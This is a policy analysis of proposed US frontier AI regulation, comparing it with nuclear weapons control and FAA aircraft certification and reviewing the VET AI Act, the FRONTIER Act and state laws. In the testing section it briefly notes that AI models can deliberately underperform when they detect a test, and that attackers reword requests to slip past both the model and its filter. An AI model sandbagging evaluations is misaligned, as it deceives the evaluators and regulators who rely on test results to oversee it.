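Baker suggests building the checks into the chips, drawing on work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's proposal, chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on. The developer would describe the training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the saved records. The method still needs to protect trade secrets and resist tampering, and it has no precedent in nuclear inspections.

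The comparison is weakest for model weights. Like warheads, they are the finished product and need strong protection against theft. But a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so the theft would not show up in an inventory the way a missing warhead would. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Whoever has the copy still needs chips to run it, but many fewer than the developer needed to train it.

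Model weights also have no separate civilian version. Reactor fuel and a warhead are different objects, and a country can have one without the other, but the same AI model can help a company fix flaws in its software and help a criminal exploit them. A ban on private nuclear weapons costs the economy almost nothing, while a ban on private frontier models would take away a product that companies use every day. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can try to remove that training.

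### The debate over the comparison

Kahn reported in 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus were suggesting an agency like the IAEA for AI. Baker's study supports a limited version of this idea. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than checks governments have already managed. Nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Disclosing data center locations seems a modest demand by comparison.

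Baker also recommends starting before the system is complete, because the strongest nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But Baker's conclusion depends on technical methods that did not yet exist in 2023, and it applies only to models that need thousands of specialized chips. Baker also expected governments to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons.

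*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty based on access to chips. Members would track their most advanced chips and follow common safeguards, and non-members could not buy such chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the nuclear system as one of the best precedents for binding rules with inspections. If China could join such a treaty, it might gain access to American chips in return for inspections. Hickenlooper's remarks about sharing technology suggest he would dislike that trade.

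Critics in Hatz's review doubt that governments would agree to any of this. Countries began negotiating over nuclear weapons after they had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and there is no comparable consensus about the dangers of AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

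Hickenlooper wants American AI to be the best in the world, so China could easily see an American plan for controlling AI the same way. Nuclear history also gives him a reason to doubt that secrecy would protect the American lead for long. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the development of the atomic bomb, notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built it. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment, hoping secrecy will keep their rivals behind.

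Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation as a model for AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to limit capable models to a few developers. They add that even if the controls worked, society would depend on a handful of companies, and a fault in one widely used model could cause damage wherever it is used. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

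Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a plan to keep an ability scarce permanently, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons, but weaker against a plan to delay its spread. If controls kept a dangerous hacking ability out of general use for six months, companies could use that time to repair their software, which is the kind of defense the two recommend.

Hatz defends the comparison differently, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear policies that failed and from ones that would fail for AI because the technologies differ. Hatz adds that the history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of nuclear technology to an international body. These are better reasons to study nuclear history than to copy nuclear law, because a senator drafting a bill has to know which rules would work for AI, and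 that depends partly on how the technologies differ.

Politicians often compare AI to nuclear weapons only to convey how dangerous it is. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" in a television interview on 20 September, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). He wanted Congress to set national rules and work with allies on international ones. As an example, he offered an Illinois law he had signed in July, which requires annual outside audits of AI companies' safety plans and disclosure of safety incidents. But that law leaves the models in private hands and is far milder than the Atomic Energy Act. Pritzker also opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, because he thought the ban could not work. Hickenlooper, who has also proposed outside auditors,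 may likewise have made the comparison only to convey the danger.

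## How airplanes are approved and what would carry over to AI

Hickenlooper's other example was the airplane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, and can ground it later if it proves dangerous.

### From application to accident investigation

A new airliner goes through these steps, most of which come from FAA's *How it Works* (2026):

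1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and briefs the FAA on the aircraft and its intended use.
2. The FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules that this design must meet. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA can write special conditions for it.
3. The manufacturer drafts plans that say how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA reviews the plans and settles what will count as success.
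4. The manufacturer builds prototypes, tests them on the ground and in the air, and corrects the faults it finds. The FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees the official flight tests.
5. If the design meets the rules, the FAA issues the type certificate.
6. The FAA audits the factory and issues a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to make copies of the approved design.
7. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which an inspector issues after examining that aircraft and its records.
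8. If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change the aircraft. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply.
9. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. It can only recommend changes, but it is free to criticize the FAA's own decisions.

A new type usually takes five to nine years to certify, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*.

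Much of the protection comes from agreeing on the rules and methods before the tests, so that a manufacturer cannot drop a test because its airplane did badly. AI developers mostly choose which results to publish, which can make a model look better than it is, as happened with DeepSeek V4.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Test flights cannot reveal very rare faults, so the FAA also requires manufacturers to analyze what might fail and how often. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades each "failure condition", such as the loss of all hydraulic power, by its effects. The worse the effects, the rarer the condition has to be:

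| Grade | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA's term for the last row is "extremely improbable". It means that the FAA does not expect the condition to occur on any airplane of that type during the type's entire operational life.

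The figure goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in the airplane's systems caused about 10% of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. To make this workable, they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk, or one in a billion per flight hour.

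Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each. That makes 3 million flight hours a year, so a failure condition exactly at the limit would cause

3,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.003

expected events a year, or one in about 333 years. If the design had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total would be 0.3 a year, or an accident every three years or so. The target is strict for each condition, but the whole airplane is that safe only if most conditions are well below the limit.

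The FAA treats the figure as an aid to judgment. A calculation is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. As a general rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

### How much testing can prove

Nobody could prove a rate of one in a billion by flying. Suppose a product fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, statisticians usually look for the p that makes this chance 5%:

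(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 299 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and 2,995 give a bound of 0.1%. A bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. The fleet in the example would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

AI tests are much cheaper than flights. Three billion short questions at one cent each would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But a test in which the model works alone for hours might cost $10, and 3 billion of those would cost $30 billion. One in a billion may also be too lenient a target for AI, because a model that answered a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day.

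The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, which a million rewordings of one question would not be. Attackers search for inputs that the testers missed, and once one works, others can copy it. The FAA largely avoids the problem of attackers because its analysis leaves out sabotage, which aviation security covers. AI models can also perform worse on purpose when they detect a test, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

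Kaur calculates how much a clean result on a typical safety test should change an estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 dangerous prompts, and the two rates are equally likely before testing. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. The test is much better at detecting common failures, since a model that failed 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 520 prompts.

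Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In a hypothetical example, a team of expert attackers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a failure rate near 1 in 1,000. Measuring the real percentages would require models that testers already know to be safe or unsafe, which are hard to get for the most serious dangers.

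A regulator could at least decide in advance when testing may stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that, as results come in, the developer recalculate an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure, and stop once the bound is below an agreed threshold. This prevents a developer from stopping whenever the results look good. The method still requires test inputs that resemble real ones, and a very low threshold requires a huge number of them.

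### Redundancy and understood designs

Engineers show that a design meets the one-in-a-billion target by combining the failure rates of separate parts, as they do when estimating a reactor's risk. Suppose an airplane has two hydraulic systems and needs only one, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Airlines can fly enough hours to check that rate. If the two systems fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the target rate.

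The result depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If one failure in 100 also disables the other system, the chance of losing both rises to roughly 1 in 10 million. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire that reaches both sets of pipes or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both systems.

Software does not wear out like a pump, so engineers cannot measure its failure rate in the same way. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a warning about this from DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software. Engineers usually cannot test a complex system exhaustively either. The FAA relies instead on "development assurance", in which engineers write down what the system must do and check at each stage that the design and the finished product meet those requirements. The checks are stricter where a failure would do more harm.

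AI developers can apply this to the ordinary software around a model, but not to the model itself, because nobody can trace a particular weight to a written requirement.

Developers can add redundancy, such as a filter that checks the model's answers. *R-BED* includes a formula for safeguards that may not be independent. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000. If the two are independent, both fail on one in a million dangerous requests. If nobody knows how they are related, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. Attackers push it toward the high end by rewording a request until it gets past both.

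### Combining evidence in a safety case

One reply to the trial-count problem is that approval need not depend on tests alone. A developer can also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

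For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could combine several kinds of evidence, none of which has to show by itself that the risk is as low as one in a billion. Experts might find that the model gives novices little useful help. The developer might also have removed dangerous material from the training data, and might block risky requests, check who its customers are and protect the weights from theft.

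Feakins and colleagues support the approach but criticize how AI researchers have used it. They think most existing safety cases for AI focus on the moment of release and amount to a claim that the developer found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers consider an airplane safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and update it until they retire the model.

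Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases distort people's judgment and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think he is describing "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. That would be a serious risk with AI, since the company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the product. A regulator would need its own experts to look for flaws in the argument.

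Even a good safety case could not credibly support a figure like one in a billion for a frontier model today. It could support a more modest claim, for example that releasing the model adds little to existing dangers.

### When a model enters service

Before an airliner first carries passengers, it can fly under an experimental certificate, but only for limited purposes such as testing, so the manufacturer earns nothing from passengers. A frontier model, however, can do valuable work for its developer long before its public release.

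A rule that applied only to public release would therefore leave a large gap. During a two-month review, for example, the company's staff could use the model to help build its successor. The review would protect the public from misuse of the released product, but it would come too late if the model had already damaged the company's own systems or had its weights stolen.

Testers have to run a model to produce the evidence for approval, so requiring approval before anyone runs it would not work either. Legislators could borrow the idea of the experimental certificate. Staff and outside evaluators could test a new model on isolated computers, but the company would need approval before giving it real work.

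*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses a similar rule that would require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones. Lorica is wary of new regulation but finds this rule more practical, at least in principle, than banning self-improvement. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

A regulator would first have to know that the model exists. The FAA learns of a new airliner years in advance, when the manufacturer applies for approval, but an AI company can train a model and use it without telling anyone. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to have "visibility" into internal models and into how far companies have automated their research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies notify the government before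 a frontier training run. Companies might later have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get permission to start. Requiring permission before training would fully solve the problem of undisclosed models, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

Another way to monitor internal use is to put evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recommends giving evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* offers a precedent from defense, where Pentagon staff work in contractors' factories and oversee production as it happens.

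The certificates for factories and individual aircraft would need more adaptation. The FAA checks each aircraft because a factory can make mistakes. Copies of a model's weights are identical, but people use them in different ways. A model that answers questions behind a filter is less dangerous than the same model running unfiltered with control of a company's computers, so a regulator might approve each type of use separately.

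### Whether an update needs new approval

AI developers change their models often, and a regulator could not repeat the full review each time. Aviation regulators distinguish between major and minor changes. A major change to an approved design needs an amended or supplemental type certificate, according to FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. For any modification, the manufacturer has to consider whether its earlier safety analysis still holds. It may need only a short statement, or it may have to produce a new analysis.

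For AI, a new app layout would clearly be a minor change, and extra training that made the model much better at hacking would be a major one. But a model can become more dangerous with no change to its weights, for example if the company lets it work longer on each problem or connects it to software that can send money. A sensible rule would require new approval for any change that undermines the evidence behind the original approval.

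The company would usually have to make that judgment first, because it knows about the change before the regulator does, and it could judge badly, as Boeing did in a similar case.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the certificate of an earlier 737. *Airworthiness Certification*, which the FAA last updated in April 2020, describes the design changes as minor. Two 737 MAX airplanes had crashed before that update, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

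One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the airplane's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing added it because larger engines in a new position had altered how the airplane handled. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

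The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this. But Boeing had graded an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure condition, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power over the tail, but kept the grade.

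Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Federal law allows this delegation, which began in the 1920s. The FAA argues that delegation adds expertise, that the agency has never let companies certify themselves, and that its own staff tested MCAS in flight. But an international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots' manuals in the United States did not explain MCAS.

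The FAA was also slow to use its powers after the first crash. It ordered a change to the flight manual and let the airplanes keep flying, even after estimating in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often the system could activate.

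Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The main reforms were:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA approves the employees who do delegated work at large manufacturers, and their supervisors face penalties for interfering with them.
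- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical design features.

The law also told the FAA to have manufacturers document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the agency added this to its guidance in 2024. In January of that year, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. This production failure shows why the FAA approves the factory separately from the design.

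An AI regulator would probably also have to delegate checks to a developer's employees, since they know the model best. Those employees would need a direct line to the regulator and protection from managers who want an early release. The regulator should also test any assumption that people will step in. A safety case might depend on staff noticing that an AI agent has started to do something harmful, but they may have only seconds to react, as the pilots did.

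### Choosing between the two models

In 2023 Microsoft's Brad Smith said civil aviation was a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei also compared AI to airplanes, along with cars and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The testers could work for an agency like the FAA or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

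Amodei thinks the nuclear comparison may become better than the aviation one, perhaps soon, if AI starts to threaten humanity as a whole. He thinks stricter rules may then be necessary. The choice between the two comparisons depends mainly on whether AI poses that threat. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators ordered changes. Each crash was terrible, but the harm was limited and the industry could learn from it. If the first serious AI failure could kill millions of people, a regulator could not rely on learning from accidents, and tight control over who may build the most powerful models would be easier to justify.

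An aviation-style regulator would also need standards like those the FAA has built up over decades, and these do not yet exist for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, which was much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would measure it.

Without such standards, approval can become arbitrary. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer knows the rules before it builds the prototype.

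Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, looks instead to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for a body with about five members and some distance from the president, though he doubts that the Supreme Court would let Congress make it independent. Lawfare describes a plan that Google adopted in June, based on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Industry would fund and run much of the work under federal supervision. That might bring in expertise quickly, but after the 737 MAX, Congress would have reason to ask how independent the people doing the checks were.

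The aviation analogy fits Hickenlooper's remarks better than the nuclear weapons one, because he wants private companies to keep moving fast. But an AI model would be obsolete after a five-year approval process, so a regulator would have to decide within weeks or months, on much weaker evidence than the FAA requires.

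## Independent testing in Hickenlooper's bills and rival plans

Hickenlooper has argued for outside checks on AI companies since early 2024. The bill he wrote for that purpose would produce guidelines for independent evaluators, but companies would not have to follow them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator. It would also override parts of the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

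### From the 2024 speech to the VET AI Act

Hickenlooper presented his "trust but verify" framework at a conference in Boulder on 5 February 2024. His office published the speech in *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024). He argued mainly from the example of social media, which he did not want to repeat with AI. He said Congress had largely let social media companies regulate themselves, and bills to restrain them had stalled while young people were harmed.

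In the speech, Hickenlooper described fairly strong auditing, in which qualified third parties would verify AI companies' claims that they comply with federal law. The auditors would need a path to certification. He worried that companies would otherwise hire the cheapest auditor who would check off the requirements. But he acknowledged that the United States had no AI laws, so auditors could have checked little beyond general rules such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

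Hickenlooper was vague about who would oversee AI. When an interviewer asked him in June 2024 what kind of third party could do it, he replied, "it's got to be somebody", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper on AI Auditing Standards*. He compared self-regulation to letting high school students grade their own papers.

Hickenlooper responded with the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act, or VET AI Act. In *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, his office initially promised recommendations for the "certification" of evaluators. When Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the bill in July 2024, his office dropped that word from the same sentence in its new release. The bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee, MeriTalk reports, but did not become law. The two senators reintroduced it on 31 July 2025,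 and AIP's bill tracker (2025) shows no action since then.

Another of his bills has had more influence on the House plans. In April 2024 he, Cantwell and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorize the US AI Safety Institute (Publicnow, 2024). The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a broad House draft released in June includes text from the 2026 version of that bill. The draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and a director to oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems.

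### What the VET AI Act would do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, would write the guidelines. The current text, *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives it one year, requires public comment on a draft and has NIST review the result at least every two years. An outside evaluator would have to:

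- have no common owner or corporate parent with the company under evaluation
- show that it is financially independent of that company
- share no employees with it
- have expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management, and know the type of system in question

The evaluator would check whether a system works as the company says and suits its intended purpose. It could also look for security weaknesses, harm to society and errors in the company's own testing. The guidelines would have to cover consumer privacy, harm to individuals, data quality, documentation and internal governance.

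These subjects are better suited to checking a hiring program for discrimination than to testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. The VET AI Act does not mention biological weapons, the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model. NIST could address some of these under the broader headings, but it would not have to.

Following the guidelines in the latest version of the bill would still be voluntary. They would suggest how a company might decide when to commission an evaluation, what to include and how much to tell the evaluator. The company could keep the results private, and the bill contains no penalties. In *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, Capito praises the bill for helping systems "that choose to adopt" the guidelines. If an evaluator found a dangerous fault, the company could keep selling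 the product, whereas the FAA can ground every airplane with a known fault.

Hickenlooper's bill therefore falls well short of his speech in Boulder, where he said that an industry with so many unknowns could not police itself. Under the bill, companies would still largely police themselves, because they would decide whether anyone may check their work.

Voluntary guidelines are useful because a legal duty to hire an evaluator achieves little until someone has defined a competent evaluation. Insurers, customers or lawmakers could later adopt NIST's definition. But the schedule is slow. After NIST publishes the guidelines, the Commerce Department would have 90 days to appoint a committee on evaluators' qualifications, which would then have a year to report. If the bill became law in January 2027, the committee's recommendations could arrive as late as April 2029.

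In his letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper asks for policies that "support a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". Both his VET AI Act and a law making evaluation compulsory would fit that wording. He also asks for rules that reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons and "hold AI companies accountable". The VET AI Act would not do that, so he would need either a much stronger version of it or someone else's bill.

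### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group that introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They developed it from the June draft. On 19 November, the day of Hickenlooper's letter, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reports.

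The July text, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Running at full speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would need about 117 days to do that much work. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
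| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, which the company could do even if the framework were weak. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

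A company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to fall into a higher group. A company that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research and sold almost nothing would need neither an auditor nor a verifier. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model requires.

For the very large developers, verification would work like this:

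1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses private verifiers that have shown they are independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer chooses one and hires it.
3. The verifier gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer may set narrow security rules, and the verifier must disclose any important limits on its work.
4. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot tone down the report first.
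5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
6. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.
7. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading human control.

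If such a risk is imminent, the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use, even if only the company's own staff use it. This power is the bill's closest equivalent to grounding an airplane. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring ten years in prison.

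The bill is weaker on faults that are not emergencies. A verifier can recommend a fix but cannot order one. The developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it fails to respond or misrepresents what it has done, but the bill does not directly require it to make the fix. The Under Secretary might add that requirement through regulations, since the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

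The safety standard is also debatable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple calculation the model passes. No aviation regulator would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe because an airplane was useful. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, and a verifier could give extra weight to very large losses. But two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

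*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technologies as the AI companies. A government office would still have to license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July text establishes that office in a single line of its definitions. The office would then have 180 days to write the main regulations.

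### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It compares with the other two as follows:

| Plan | Outside evaluators | Who can stop a model | State law |
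|---|---|---|---|
| VET AI Act | Independent, no license | Nobody | Unchanged |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | No license | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

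The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act without first going to court. The company can ask the department for a hearing, but it generally has to wait for a final order before it can go to court. Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge first. That protects a company from an arbitrary order, which Anthropic has reason to fear after the administration restricted its models in June, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act instead guards against arbitrary orders by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

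Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that Senate negotiators were debating another approach, a "duty of care". Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An independent evaluation would be useful proof, so the duty could fit well with Hickenlooper's ideas. But "reasonable" is open to interpretation, and if developers had to provide proof only on request, much would depend on how often the Secretary asked.

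### State laws and preemption

State laws already impose some of these duties, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) outlines the rules in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

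Illinois's SB 315, which Pritzker signed in July, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its annual audits don't begin until 2028. According to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, these audits are the first that any state has required of large frontier developers.

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, has caused more trouble for the House plan than the testing rules have. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, opposed the preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*,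 Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

The July bill is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, enforce consumer law and set rules for their own use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

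Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive the safety reports and sue companies that break the federal rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. The main objection to preemption is that if the federal rules proved weak, states could not pass stronger ones.

The July text has two further problems, both in its preemption clause. The clause protects every AI developer, but only the very large ones need a verifier, so a state could not require a similar check on a company below the federal thresholds. It also has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. If the bill became law in January 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its own framework rule a year before the federal one applied. California could reply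 that its existing rule is not a "new" obligation, but the sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to displace it.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. Members of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee who knew the company had misled its verifier would need a different channel and protection from dismissal.

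Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state laws, and his VET AI Act would not change them. If he backed a compulsory federal system, he would have to decide how much state power to give up for it.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has its own plan for outside audits. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September.

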